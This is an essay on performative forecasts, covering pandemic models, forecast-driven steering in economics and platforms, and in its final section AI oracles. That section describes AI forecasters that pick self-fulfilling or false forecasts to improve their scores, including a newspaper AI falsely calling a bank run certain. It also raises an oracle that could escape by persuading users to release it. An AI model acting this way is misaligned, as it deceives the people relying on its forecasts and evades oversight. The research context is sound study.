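The advisers belonged to SAGE, the group that guided Britain's early response. At first, they listed measures that could serve various goals and left ministers to choose the goal. By 9 March, they had endorsed the goal of slowing the epidemic but still offered a choice of measures. On 18 March, two days after first discussing the Imperial paper, they said schools had to close immediately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that a graph in the paper may have contributed to this change. It compared projected demand for critical care beds with the number available, and some members may not have realised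 how large the gap was.

The government changed its strategy on the day the report came out, and introduced almost all of the recommended measures within days. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the report's influence on advisers and ministers well documented. But the timing alone doesn't show how much difference the model made. According to Ferguson and colleagues, new data from Italy and Britain had just doubled the estimated need for critical care, and the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could provide. Ministers might have acted on this information without the report, though perhaps later.

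Critics could call the model too pessimistic by comparing actual deaths with its scenario without measures, even though a change of policy doesn't make conditional projections wrong. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think this reputation for pessimism may have contributed to the government's reluctance to follow SAGE's advice and impose a short lockdown in autumn 2020.

They describe the direct influence on the public as more speculative, but it would be the hardest to correct for. In Germany, a rule in force for most of the pandemic allowed a household to meet only one other person at a time. People could obey it by seeing the same friend every week or a different friend every night, with very different effects on infections. A frightening projection might persuade them to keep to the same friend. In the Imperial model, the number representing how much social distancing reduced contacts was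 among the three that most affected the results. Projections that made people more careful would also have changed the correct value of that number.

### Did epidemic models overestimate deaths?

Some COVID-19 forecasters built the public's reaction into their models, but not all did. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 386 models and found seven that published regular, dated forecasts for enough countries to compare. The researchers belonged to the team that produced one of the seven. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1% after one week and 27% after twelve. At six weeks, three of the models were about 9 or 10% too low, and the others were relatively unbiased. Several models had greatly overestimated deaths in earlier months, especially in Asia and sub-Saharan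 Africa.

Friedman and colleagues found that Imperial's model tended to overestimate transmission substantially, even in the first four weeks of a forecast. This model covered many countries and was separate from the one behind Report 9, so the comparison doesn't test Report 9's projections. The multi-country model's main scenario assumed that people's movements and government measures would stay as they were. Under that assumption, if each infected person infects more than one other, cases grow exponentially until immunity slows the spread. Such growth seldom lasted in practice, and Friedman and colleagues thought this was probably because people and governments reacted.

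It matters whether people reacted to the epidemic or to the forecast. Friedman and colleagues wrote about reactions to worsening circumstances. Van Basshuysen and colleagues added that people also react to new projections, an explanation Ortmann attributes to Friedman and colleagues. Someone who stays at home because the local hospital is full would do so without any forecast. In that case, the forecast is wrong because the modellers left out part of how epidemics work, not because publishing it changed anything. The two reactions are difficult to separate, since people often hear about current cases and projections in the same news report.

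### Two reactions to build in

In *Managing Performative Models*, Khosrowi (2023) distinguishes two responses to performativity. On the mitigation view, modellers should build people's reaction into the model so that it no longer spoils the forecast. On the appraisal view, a model's effects can count in its favour, for instance if its predictions steer the public's behaviour in a desirable way. Khosrowi, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper on pandemic models, finds neither view fully compelling.

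Ortmann sets out the mitigation view in two equations. A model without the reaction has the form

I(t) = F(t) + e,

where I(t) is the number of new infections in period t, F(t) covers the disease and its environment, and e is an error term. To endogenise the reaction, the modeller adds a function P:

I(t) = F(t) + P(I(t + 1)) + e.

P is the effect of the model's prediction for the next period on infections in this period. If people stay at home now because they hear that next week will be bad, P is negative. The prediction appears on both sides of the equation, so a modeller who wants a long-term forecast may have to solve for an equilibrium, as in the fixed-point problem.

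A simpler example, in which people react to a forecast for the same week, shows how this differs from a reaction to the disease. Say a town has 1,000 new cases this week and would have 2,000 next week if nobody changed their behaviour. Residents can see that many people are ill, and their caution would reduce next week's figure to 1,500 without any forecast. Publishing a forecast prevents further cases, equal to a third of the number forecast. Three models would then give these results:

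| Reactions in the model | Published forecast | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 833 |
| To current cases | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| To current cases and to the forecast | 1,125 | 1,125 |

The second model can calculate each week from the one before. The third model, which is the only correct one, is also the only one that has to account for the effect of its own publication.

### Do models with built-in behaviour forecast better?

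Most Covid-19 forecasters left out at least part of the reaction. According to the 2023 paper *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that government policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

Modellers can take behaviour from outside data, such as records of people's movements, or have the simulation produce it. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* calls the first kind of behaviour model exogenous and the second endogenous. Outside data are useful for explaining the past, but they end on the day of the forecast. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), researchers who used published contact data had to assume that contacts would stay at their latest level for the next four weeks.

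They instead had a language model estimate how people would behave. For the first week, they gave it the latest hospital admissions, and it estimated how much people would mix. They put this estimate into a model of transmission, which projected new admissions. The language model then used the projected admissions to estimate mixing for the following week, and so on for four weeks. The simulated public could therefore become more careful as the epidemic grew, although government policies stayed fixed.

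Some evidence favours including the public's reaction. In 2022, *Enhancing long-term forecasting* examined which features of American models of Covid-19 deaths were associated with accuracy. Of these, allowing transmission to change in response to the epidemic helped most. The researchers then built a simple model with this feature and a few others, such as seasonal changes in transmission, and its forecasts were about as good as those of the best existing models. They chose the features after seeing which ones were associated with accuracy, so a new epidemic would be a stricter test.

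*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) more directly compares two versions of an SEIR model, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. The standard version included seasonal changes, and the other also let behaviour change during the epidemic. In Texas, Arizona and California, the standard version predicted that infections would fall quickly and missed a later rise. The behavioural version reduced the typical error by 31 to 56% over periods of 60 and 90 days. Elsewhere, the two versions were about equally accurate at 60 days, and the standard one was slightly better at 90. The researchers concluded that including behaviour helps most when the seasons alone can't explain why an epidemic speeds up or slows down.

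Other studies report that behavioural models fit past outbreaks better. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) reports this for Covid-19, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. In its models, rising cases cause alarm, which reduces transmission until cases fall and people relax. A good fit to the past is weaker evidence than a good forecast, because adding an adjustable part to a model usually lets it fit old data more closely.

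The people in these models react to the state of the epidemic. In the town, including that reaction would move a modeller from the first row of the table to the second. The results support building in reactions to the disease, but they don't show that anyone can predict how the public will react to a published forecast.

### Ortmann's four objections

Ortmann accepts that endogenising could improve both accuracy and our understanding of performativity. He gives four reasons why it isn't a complete solution.

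Modellers may lack the data or resources to predict how the public will react to a forecast, or the relationship between forecast and behaviour may be too unstable to track. In epidemics, van Basshuysen and colleagues note, people grow tired of restrictions and can lose trust in experts, so an estimate of their response made in the spring may be wrong by the autumn. Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic modeling, good and bad*, argues more generally that causes in a pandemic work differently in different contexts, which counts against any model that assumes they are stable.

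A rough estimate of the public's reaction can still be better than none. If the town's residents react to forecasts half as strongly as the modeller thinks, a corrected forecast of 1,125 is followed by about 1,313 cases, an error of 188. An uncorrected forecast of 1,500 would be followed by 1,250 cases, an error of 250. But if residents react only a tenth as strongly as the modeller thinks, the correction increases the error from 50 to 338. Modellers therefore need at least a rough idea of how strong the reaction is before they correct for it. Ortmann complains that the literature offers no guidance for cases in which they have no such estimate.

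**A simpler model is sometimes better.** Scientists can have good reason to prefer a simple model to a slightly more accurate one, for example because it is easier to check. The forecasts for American states partly support this objection, because including behaviour did not improve them in some states. But the simple model from 2022 matched much more elaborate ones, so a model can include the public's reaction and stay simple.

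**People may react to the improved model too.** Ortmann thinks that modellers who correct for each new reaction could go on building larger models forever. This is Morgenstern's regress again, and the fixed-point theorem answers part of it. In the town, the same rule gives the reaction to a forecast of 2,000 and to one of 1,125, so one correction is enough. The objection still applies if the correction changes the rule itself. For example, residents who learn that the forecast already allows for their caution might decide to leave the caution to others.

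Ortmann also says that endogenising is unlikely to eliminate a forecast's influence, but that is no objection to using it to make forecasts accurate.

**Choosing the accurate forecast also means choosing an outcome.** Ortmann considers this the most important objection and credits it to Khosrowi. The town has 833 cases if the office publishes 2,000, and 1,125 if it publishes the accurate figure. An office that can foresee this and publishes 1,125 accepts 292 more cases for the sake of accuracy, but also spares residents some of the disruption of staying at home. Whichever figure it publishes, an unelected office affects how much illness and disruption the town will have.

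Every alternative also means choosing an outcome. Leaving the reaction out of the model leads to 833 cases and more disruption, while publishing nothing leads to 1,500 cases and less disruption. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer a model without the reaction. But it does mean that modellers who include the reaction cannot claim they have only described the world and left the choice of outcome to others.

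### Crediting a model for its effects

The more a model changes behaviour, the less accurate its forecasts may look, and the less suitable it seems as a basis for further advice if models are judged by accuracy alone. Van Basshuysen and colleagues therefore take the appraisal view, which judges an epidemic model by its effects as well as its predictions. If Report 9 helped to prevent deaths, that would count in its favour, much as we credit a doctor whose warning leads a patient to change his habits.

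Bad effects would count against a model. Van Basshuysen and colleagues mention that some people may have taken the gap between pessimistic scenarios and actual deaths as a reason to doubt that the pandemic was serious. Modellers may also have drawn attention away from economic and psychological harm by concentrating on deaths and critical care beds. The paper leaves open how to weigh such effects against accuracy, or whether accuracy should always come first.

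To prevent abuse, van Basshuysen and colleagues add a rule of "no wishful modelling". Scientists may consider a model's effects only when judging it afterwards, and should not build, choose or release a model because of what they hope it will do. They worry that scientists who adjusted a model to influence people would be imposing their own values, and that the public would have less reason to believe the model.

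Even afterwards, a model's effects are hard to judge. For Report 9, it is hard to separate the report's influence from the effects of new data from Italy and people's fear of the disease. Critics also disagree about whether the report's effects were good, since lockdowns also did harm. A model can also have good effects by luck. If a programming error had doubled the projected deaths and frightened people into preventing an epidemic, the result might be welcome, but it would be no reason to trust the model next time.

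Ortmann has a more basic objection to van Basshuysen and colleagues' suggestion that influencing events could be one of a model's purposes. He argues that a purpose concerns the future; nobody can aim today to have gone to bed early yesterday. He also thinks their comparison with a doctor conflicts with their rule, because a doctor who warns a patient hopes in advance that the warning will work.

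### Keeping preferences out of the model

Khosrowi proposes another safeguard, the principle of orthogonality. As Ortmann explains it, the choices scientists make when building and using a model should not depend on which social outcome they prefer. A scientist who favours strict lockdowns should make the same choices as one who opposes them. People with the authority to decide, such as elected politicians, would choose which outcome to pursue. Khosrowi suggests that institutions could help to separate modelling from that decision, but concedes that the principle is more of an aspiration than a solution.

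In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their assumptions about the impact of each measure were plausible and largely pessimistic. Planners often have good reason to be cautious, so their pessimism doesn't suggest a hidden motive. The orthogonality principle would allow these assumptions if the team would have made them regardless of its views on lockdowns. But an outsider can't observe what the same scientists would have done with different political views, and the scientists themselves may not know.

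Ortmann argues that both safeguards require scientists to ignore effects they can foresee, which he calls "ex-ante ignorance". A scientist who expects a forecast to do harm would have to release it anyway. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, the scientist would also mislead people by presenting the outcome as inevitable. Ortmann adds that putting accuracy ahead of people's welfare is itself a moral judgement that many people would reject.

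The charge of ignorance is too strong in one respect. Under orthogonality, scientists can still study how people will react, which they must do if they want to endogenise the reaction, and they can warn ministers about it. But they may not choose a forecast based on whether the reaction would be good or bad. In the earlier example of a bank with two accurate forecasts, a 2% and a 98% chance of failure, the scientist could know that the second would ruin the depositors and still have no permissible reason to prefer the first. Ortmann's objection is convincing in this case, because the scientist could avoid the harm without losing any accuracy.

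### A duty to foresee harm

Other philosophers think scientists must consider the effects of their work in advance, at least when it could do harm. Marion Godman and Caterina Marchionni, in *What should scientists do about (harmful) interactive effects?* (2022), write about groups of people who change in response to being studied or theorised about. Research on such a group can add to a stigma or reinforce an inequality, and they argue that the scientists who do it are responsible for foreseeing its harmful effects. Ortmann thinks they also defend a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and says they consider how institutions could help scientists do this in the interests of the people affected.

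The duty to avoid harm is less demanding than a duty to aim for the best outcome. People who disagree about the ideal pandemic policy may still agree that a forecast should not start a panic or lead people to blame a minority. In an epidemic, however, this duty is often not enough to decide what to publish. More infections are a harm, but so are closed schools and lost jobs, and the scientist still has to decide which is worse.

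van Basshuysen has since moved in the same direction. The 2021 paper said that judgements about a model's effects should have no bearing on whether scientists release it. In *Performative Power in Science*, he writes that scientists should try to anticipate very detrimental effects and avoid causing them. He still doesn't hold scientists responsible for everything their forecasts do. They should answer for the quality of what they publish, but in his view a democratic society as a whole shares responsibility for how much influence a forecast has. He is less concerned that forecasts change behaviour than that a single group of scientists might gain more influence than the quality of its work justifies.

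## When is it legitimate to steer people with a forecast?

Steering people with a forecast can be legitimate. Central banks publish forecasts partly to influence prices, and governments hire economists to design auctions that steer bidders. Winsberg and Harvard are therefore too strict when they write, in 2022, that influencing events "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". But their reasons do count against forecasters who hide what they are doing or distort the figures to do it.

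Winsberg and Harvard argue that ministers considering a lockdown need to know how many deaths it would prevent, so that they can decide whether it is worth the harm. If modellers publish an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home, they make that decision for everyone. Winsberg and Harvard add that the modellers decide "blind", because they too are relying on biased results.

Van Basshuysen (2023) replies in *Austinian model evaluation* that influence need not distort such decisions. When ministers read a projection, nobody has acted on it yet, so its effects can't have biased the figures. He also considers a published model in which the risk of catching a disease falls as more people get vaccinated. Early readers see a high risk and get vaccinated. Later readers see that enough others are vaccinated and decide not to do the same. The model has changed the risk, but each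 reader judged the risk correctly at the time. He thinks it would be illegitimate for a modeller to exaggerate the risk to get more people vaccinated, even if the public gained overall, because that influence would rely on deception.

Part of this dispute is about what "performative" means. Ortmann points out that if the term covers a doctor's honest advice to exercise, influencing people is obviously a legitimate purpose. If it excludes honest advice, defending influence starts to look like defending lies. But honesty doesn't always make influence legitimate. In the earlier example of a bank with two accurate forecasts, publishing a 98% chance of failure would ruin the depositors without telling them anything false.

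### Four possible wrongs

Ortmann calls steering paternalist if scientists make a decision for other people's benefit without their consent, whether or not those people agree that it benefits them. He draws four possible wrongs from the debate:

- Hiding the act ("act obfuscation"). The scientist appears to be informing people but is really trying to get them to do something.
- Exceeding one's role ("act appropriation"). When a politician says "we will win the war", everyone knows that the aim is to rally people. Scientists have no such licence.
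- Misdescribing the target ("target obfuscation"). The forecast leaves out something that matters, such as the public's own caution, and so makes the outcome look worse or less avoidable than it is.
- Imposing a contested outcome ("target outcome"). Reasonable people disagree about whether a lockdown is worth its costs, and a forecast that brings one about overrules some of them.

A forecaster can commit one of these wrongs without the others. A health minister who exaggerates a risk has a mandate to change behaviour but still misdescribes the disease. A scientist who openly publishes a worst case to keep people at home hides nothing but may still exceed a scientist's role.

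### Auctions and central banks

Auction design is the clearest case of legitimate steering. Suppose a government is selling a radio licence that is worth 100 million to one company and 80 million to another, but only the companies know these values. If the winner pays its own bid, each company has a reason to bid less than the licence is worth to it. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, neither company can gain by bidding more or less than the licence is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The first company wins and pays 80 million.

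Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible. A model based on this rule predicts the bids well because the government then adopts the rule. Van Basshuysen describes the designers as trying to make the world resemble the model. They have used similar methods to assign school places and match organ donors with patients. But some European countries copied Britain's successful auction of 3G mobile licences without paying enough attention to local differences, and their auctions failed.

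Ortmann finds none of the four wrongs here. The economists work openly and at the government's request, everyone knows the rules could be different, and the government answers for the result. The bidders may not have consented, but a democratic authority chose the rules. He concedes that economists may have quietly influenced the government's choice of goal.

This is enough to show that the answer isn't "never". However, an auction changes what people gain from their actions, so a bidder who has read the economists' model still has no reason to bid differently. A forecast changes what people believe will happen, and someone who learns that it was exaggerated may stop believing it.

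Central banks come closer to steering by forecast. Ortmann, following Khosrowi, suggests that they may have a licence or even a duty to publish predictions that anchor inflation expectations, so that firms and workers keep expecting low and stable inflation. Suppose next year's inflation will be 1% plus half the rate firms expect. Firms now expect 4%, which would produce 3% inflation. If the bank forecasts 2% and every firm believes it, inflation will be 2%.

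Whether this works depends on how far the announcement moves expectations. If firms lower their expectations only halfway, from 4% to 3%, inflation will be 2.5% and the 2% forecast will be wrong. A forecast of about 2.7% would have been accurate. A bank that wants low inflation therefore has a reason to publish a forecast it knows is too low. Its mandate allows it to steer inflation, but it would still be misdescribing the economy, and firms might trust its next forecast less. It could avoid this by announcing 2% as its target and publishing its honest forecast separately.

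Guidance about interest rates is different because the central bank sets the rate and can make its own statement true. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Ortmann notes that the speech became famous for "supposedly" saving the currency single-handedly. Even if it did, Draghi was promising action by an institution that could act, so the speech is poor evidence of how much a forecast alone moves expectations, especially one from a scientist with no such power.

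### The tragedy of the commons

In Ortmann's hard case, scientists may be steering people even though nobody asked them to. Researchers often describe climate change as a tragedy of the commons, in which countries ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expressed "high confidence" in this description.

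Suppose that when either of two countries cuts emissions, it costs that country 3 and benefits each country by 2. Each gains 1 if both cut and nothing if neither does. But whatever the other does, each country is better off by 1 if it doesn't cut, so neither cuts.

The philosopher Matthew Kopec worried in 2017 that this description could be self-fulfilling. A government that believes it may conclude that it is rational to keep emitting, and if enough governments think so, the description becomes true. Ortmann and his co-author Walter Veit replied that, if this is happening, researchers should switch to more hopeful models. For example, if clean energy also saved a country 1.5 in fuel costs, cutting emissions would leave it better off by 0.5 whatever the other country did. In other models, countries deal with each other repeatedly and cooperation can develop over time.

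Ortmann says the evidence doesn't determine which of these models is right, so researchers have to choose partly by their values. That claim is more plausible for a model's general form than for its numbers. Researchers can try to measure whether clean energy saves a country 0.5 or 1.5. A researcher who chose 1.5 because it sounded encouraging would be misdescribing what the model is meant to represent.

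From this case Ortmann builds a general argument, which applies only if a model is already affecting what it describes:

- The scientist can keep using the model, stop publishing, or replace it with another.
- Each of these affects the outcome. Even silence does, because it takes away information that people would have used.
- Each is paternalist, because the scientist can't get the consent of everyone affected and every option favours some outcome.
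- The scientist has to do one of these things, so at least one must be justified.

Which option is justified depends on the case. For climate change, Ortmann thinks that keeping the tragedy model would involve all four wrongs if the model is self-fulfilling. Scientists would appear to be only describing the crisis while making it worse, which is not their role and which hardly anyone wants. They would also be presenting failure as rationally necessary.

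If scientists can't avoid choosing, we can't blame them merely for having chosen, but it doesn't follow that they may hide their reasons. Ortmann replies that disclosure isn't always possible. A summary for policymakers, for instance, has no room for an elaborate account of its likely effects. But scientists could add one sentence saying that the tragedy disappears if clean energy saves countries enough money. Ortmann himself recommends looking for ways to turn hidden cases into open ones, like auctions. He gives the example of activist researchers who try to undo harmful ideas left by colonialism and are open about their aim.

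The climate case also depends on whether the tragedy model discourages cooperation. Ortmann finds Kopec convincing on this, but the reasons he reports (the model is simple, seems to explain a lot and has scientific approval) don't show how negotiators react to it. Governments might instead conclude from the model that they need a treaty. Ortmann and Veit answer that if the model is false, people won't behave as it assumes, and advice drawn from it won't have its intended effect. But the model could still lead governments to seek a treaty, since a warning can work even when it is exaggerated.

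### What happens when people notice

Zezulka and Genin argue that steering tends to defeat itself once people notice it. In their invented example, modellers predict jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment for caseworkers in two Austrian cities. Caseworkers in Vienna give places on the best training courses to high-risk jobseekers, while those in Graz give them to moderate-risk ones. The modellers want to narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects, so in Graz they label more unemployed women as moderate-risk.

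Suppose Graz reserves its places for people with scores between 30% and 50%. The modellers publish a score of 45% for a woman whose real risk is 60%, so she gets a place. Later, the caseworkers notice that scores have fallen. If they decide that every score is about 15 points too low, they will read hers as 60% and turn her down. They will also turn down a woman with an accurate score of 40%, because they will read it as 55%. The places will go to people with scores between 15% and 35%, who in Zezulka and Genin's example are more likely to be men.

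The modellers had tried to allow for the caseworkers' reaction, but steering the caseworkers changed that reaction. Zezulka and Genin draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who feel deceived in this way start to act strategically in return.

They also object that steering assumes an agreed goal. If ministers are still arguing about who should get training, scores that modellers have adjusted to narrow the gender gap can't inform the argument, because they already contain one side's answer. Telling the ministers about the adjustment would be honest but would give them a reason not to use the scores. The modellers could avoid both problems by predicting each person's risk with and without the course.

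The example shows how steering could fail but not how often it does. The caseworkers in Graz could compare new scores with old ones, but someone reading a single forecast has nothing to compare it with. Steering that nobody notices may keep working, so the risk of discovery doesn't protect people from it.

### Influence that the research doesn't deserve

Research can also steer people unintentionally. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen names two ways in which influence can exceed the quality of the work: a "monopoly", in which a single poor result has great influence, and a "tyranny of the majority", in which many similar poor results have great influence together.

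Van Basshuysen's main case is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economies tend to shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Politicians in many countries used it to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and two co-authors found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in the method. By then, many other economists had published results that agreed with the paper, which probably added to its influence. Van Basshuysen doesn't say how much austerity the paper caused, and governments may have wanted to cut spending anyway. But if the cuts slowed growth in indebted countries, later data would have seemed to support the paper's claim.

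Van Basshuysen thinks scientists are responsible for the quality of their work, but universities, journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much influence it gains, which scientists often can't control. Epidemiologists, for example, could hardly have foreseen the sudden demand for their forecasts in early 2020. He recommends more variety in whom universities hire, which methods journals accept and which experts governments consult. He doesn't want every view to have equal influence, because that would misrepresent subjects such as global warming, on which most scientists have good reason to agree.

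The debt paper also shows how hard it would be to match influence to quality. Before 2013, an institution that tried would have seen a paper by two Harvard economists that had a good deal of support. More variety among experts might not have exposed the error, because someone had to check the spreadsheet to find it. Scientists also can't leave all responsibility for their influence to others. Van Basshuysen cites the economist Diane Coyle's observation that confident, extreme statements attract more attention than modest ones, so an author who leaves out the caveats is partly responsible for the attention that follows.

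### Platforms and their users

On a platform, influence can come from an item's position rather than its quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the search experiment described earlier to estimate how much of a shopping-comparison site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. If the site loses about 53% of these clicks when it is moved down, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. They get the 53% by taking the experiment's largest effect, a 66% loss, and reducing it by a fifth to be cautious. Applying the same reduction to the 44% loss caused by a simple swap would give about 20%.

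Competition authorities have brought cases over this kind of steering. In 2021 the General Court of the European Union found that Google had favoured its own shopping service by displaying it more prominently and ranking rivals lower. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 complaint that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers away" from offers outside its "Buy Box".

These cases are about harm to competitors, but Ortmann's list helps show what is wrong from the user's side. Users expect a search engine to rank results, so ranking them doesn't exceed its role. But if it moves its own service up for profit and presents the list as the most useful results, it hides what it is doing and misdescribes the results, which it would not do with a clearly labelled advertisement.

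Competition can also reduce a platform's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in a simple economic model, two platforms with perfectly interchangeable services have no power to steer users, because users can switch. Real services are rarely perfectly interchangeable.

A platform can steer people without showing them anything false, and checking each post for accuracy would not reveal this. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) is a theoretical study of a platform that chooses whose posts each user sees. Users want to act in line with others, but they can't see the whole network and have only a rough idea of how the platform selects posts. In the model, the overall result depends on which posts circulate, not on which users see them. For example, residents of a town in a drought might decide how much water to save partly by looking at what others do. If the platform showed more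 posts from the keenest savers, everyone would save more, and if it showed more from the least keen, everyone would save less.

#### Users who steer back

Users can also influence the platform, since it learns from their data. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a strategy in which members of a group add the same rare mark to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pair it with the label they want the platform to learn. Let α be the group's share of the population and ξ the share of ordinary data that would carry the mark anyway. If the platform learns the best possible rule from the combined data, the chance that it gives a marked item the desired label is at least

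1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

If the group makes up 1% of the population and the mark occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, the chance is at least 90%. About ten in eleven marked items then come from the group, so the platform learns to associate the mark with the group's label. If the mark occurs in 1% of ordinary data, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1%. Suppose the desired label is "promote this" and promotion adds 100 euros to a video's revenue. A 90% chance of promotion is then worth at least 90 euros on average, provided the mark itself doesn't put viewers off.

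Researchers have studied such strategies in music streaming, where users alter their playlists to get little-known artists recommended more often. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the strategy hardly affected the quality of the service and left other users' recommendations largely unchanged. Altering one playlist achieved little, so the method depends on recruiting enough people. The researchers had not yet built an app to organise them.

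*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses groups who deliberately interact with content that a recommender would otherwise suppress. It gives conditions under which this improves some users' recommendations without making anyone's worse, and supports the analysis with data from the book site GoodReads. Under common assumptions about what platforms want, successful strategies also benefit the platform, so it would have little reason to stop them.

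Some groups' aims are less harmless. Other researchers have studied how ride-hailing drivers could raise prices, which passengers would have to pay without having agreed to them. A group that uses a hidden watermark also conceals its actions and gives the platform misleading data. Its members may have a good reason, especially if they have no other way to influence a powerful company, but they are still steering others without consent. They also face the same problem as the modellers in Graz. The guarantee assumes that the platform simply learns from the data it receives, so it fails if the platform notices the mark and removes the marked items.

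## Can an AI forecaster be trained not to exploit its influence?

In theory, developers can train an AI forecaster not to exploit its influence by grading it so that influencing events doesn't improve its score. The known methods all have drawbacks, such as hiding some of the forecasts or making some decisions at random, and most of the evidence for them comes from proofs and small simulations. A forecaster trained this way would still affect people, but the aim is to stop it from choosing forecasts because their effects would improve its score.

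The question comes from research on oracle AIs, capable systems that can only answer questions and so look safer than systems that can spend money or run programs on their own. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly isolated oracle can affect the world through its answers, because people ask it questions in order to act on what it tells them. They plan for the worst case, in which an extremely intelligent oracle gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. A much less cunning oracle can also do harm, for instance by giving a forecast that starts a bank run.

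### Two forecasts that would both come true

Suppose people ask an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this year. If it reports 50%, some depositors leave and the bank has a 50% chance of failing. If it reports 95%, many more leave and the chance is 95%, so either forecast would be accurate.

The expected squared error of an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%. A system that chooses the forecast with the lowest expected error will therefore steer the outcome by reporting 95%, which nearly doubles the bank's chance of failing.

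Training on past events doesn't directly reward a forecaster for exploiting its influence. If the event is a bank failure, the bank has already failed or survived, so the forecast can't affect the outcome, and the honest probability has the lowest expected error. Training on new events doesn't directly reward exploiting influence either, if each update treats the latest outcomes as given. If a system gives such banks a 50% chance of failing and half of them fail, these updates don't reward it for changing its forecast.

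A preference for 95% can arise if the training calculation includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes other ways it could arise without anyone intending it:

- The system may search through possible forecasts and compare the scores it expects from them.
- Developers or customers may keep the systems whose forecasts come true most often. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training showed this kind of selection at work.
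- A system trained only on history may behave differently once its forecasts can affect events.

The last possibility is hard to rule out because "predict what will happen after people read this" and "predict what would happen if nobody read this" give the same answers on historical training data. They differ only after release. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes want an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own forecasts, but they think one that ignores them completely is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

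No published experiment seems to have tested whether language-model forecasters exploit their influence. The usual tests can't show this because the model's forecasts don't affect the answers to their questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses a related problem, in which a model could improve its chance of winning a forecasting contest by answering every related question as if one election result were certain. This would exploit the contest's rules without changing the election, and it is unclear whether current models do it. A direct test would need people, or simulated people, who react to the forecasts. Researchers could then compare models that had been rewarded for accuracy, measured after those reactions, with models that had not.

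### Why honesty stops earning the best score

Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, an honest probability earns the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that do affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it equals the probability that the forecaster would assign to the outcome after publishing it, so an honest forecast is a fixed point.

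Let p be the forecast and f(p) the probability of the event once people have reacted. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score under any proper rule has the form

S = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p),

where G is a convex curve and g is its slope. G(p) is the expected score when the forecast is accurate. For squared error it is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 50% and rises towards either end.

If the forecaster moves slightly away from an honest forecast, its score changes at the rate g(p) × f′(p), where f′(p) measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if G is flat there. Otherwise, a small enough move in one direction always raises the score, because the gain from a more predictable outcome is proportional to the size of the move, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with its square. Oesterheld and colleagues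 proved that if the response varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one between 0 and 100%.

The same calculation limits the exaggeration. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast misses the true probability by at most

L × |p − ½|,

where L is the greatest strength of the response. In the school with weak positive feedback, L is 0.2 and the model with the lowest error forecasts 66.7%, which is 16.7 points from 50%. A fifth of that is 3.3 points, exactly the amount by which that forecast was too high. With L at 0.2, the error can never exceed 10 points.

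With stronger influence, honest forecasts may not even be among the best. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run, with the response

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so an AI choosing only between those two would have no reason to favour a run. But it would get the lowest expected error, 0.054, by falsely telling the newspaper that a run is certain, which would raise the chance of a run to 94.6%.

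Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear responses. On average, the best-scoring forecast was about as wrong as one that puts one outcome's probability 7 percentage points too high and another's 7 points too low. Because the responses weren't drawn from real cases, errors in practice could be larger or smaller.

#### Changing the scoring rule

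For yes-or-no questions, another scoring rule can make the errors as small as developers like. If g(p) is the exponential function e^(Kp), the largest possible error is L/K. If L is 0.2, setting K to 20 keeps every forecast within one percentage point of the truth.

But this rule penalizes a small error about 22,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. An AI trained with it would have little reason to learn the difference between a probability of 20% and one of 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with similarly tight limits has stakes that vary exponentially, and that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

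An exponential rule also favours some honest forecasts over others. Under this one, the expected score of an accurate forecast rises with p, so the newspaper's AI would report roughly 90% rather than 10%. Developers could reverse the rule to favour the lowest probability, but they would then have to decide for each question which outcome they wanted to make less likely, and they would be using the AI to bring that about.

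### Rewarding only self-consistency

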